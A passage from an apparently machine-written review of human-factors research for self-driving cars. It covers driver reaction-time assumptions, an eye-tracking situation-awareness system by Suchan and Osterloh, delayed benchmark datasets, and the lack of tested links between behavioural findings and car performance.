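which the car would cover in 0.3 seconds before braking. The comparison would therefore turn on about three-tenths of a second in the assumed human response. It would also leave out anything a person might have done beforehand. Participants in the virtual-reality drive slowed down when the street became complex, and a model that only reacts would give human drivers no credit for this. The point matters for Britain's standard of a careful and competent driver.

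The closest link between this research and the semantic program is a system for cars that still need a human driver. *Assessing Drivers' Situation Awareness in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Suchan and Osterloh, 2023) addresses the moment when the automation can't continue and the driver has to take over. An eye tracker records which parts of the scene the driver has looked at. An answer set program combines this record with what the car has detected to model how the driver understands the scene and expects it to develop. If the driver seems to have missed something, such as a car coming up from behind, the display can draw attention to it. Suchan and Osterloh present the system in simulated and real driving.

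Kondyli's result on visual cues suggests that such prompts could help. But participants in the earlier experiment often looked straight at a change without reporting it, so a program that treats every object the driver has looked at as one the driver knows about will sometimes be wrong.

Researchers could compare all these methods on test scenes, but the promised dataset has been slow to arrive. In 2020, Kondyli and Bhatt described a collection of 20 real scenes covering 15 scenarios, with virtual-reality variations, as work in progress. In 2021, Suchan and colleagues also described their own benchmark as work in progress. It is unclear whether the group has released the full set. The tracking scores in its 2025 software paper still come from the standard MOT 2017 videos, which were not selected for gestures, hidden cyclists or visuospatial complexity.

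None of these studies put a behavioural finding into a working self-driving car and showed that the car then drove better. Companies may have done this privately, and Waymo's use of a human model shows that they take the subject seriously. But after a decade of research, Lee and Domeyer still say the field needs clear performance criteria and thresholds, based on models of how road users behave, to influence design. In one fairly simple test, researchers could run the same planner with two pedestrian models, one that includes head direction and one that doesn't, and count collisions and needless stops at a few hundred simulated crossings.
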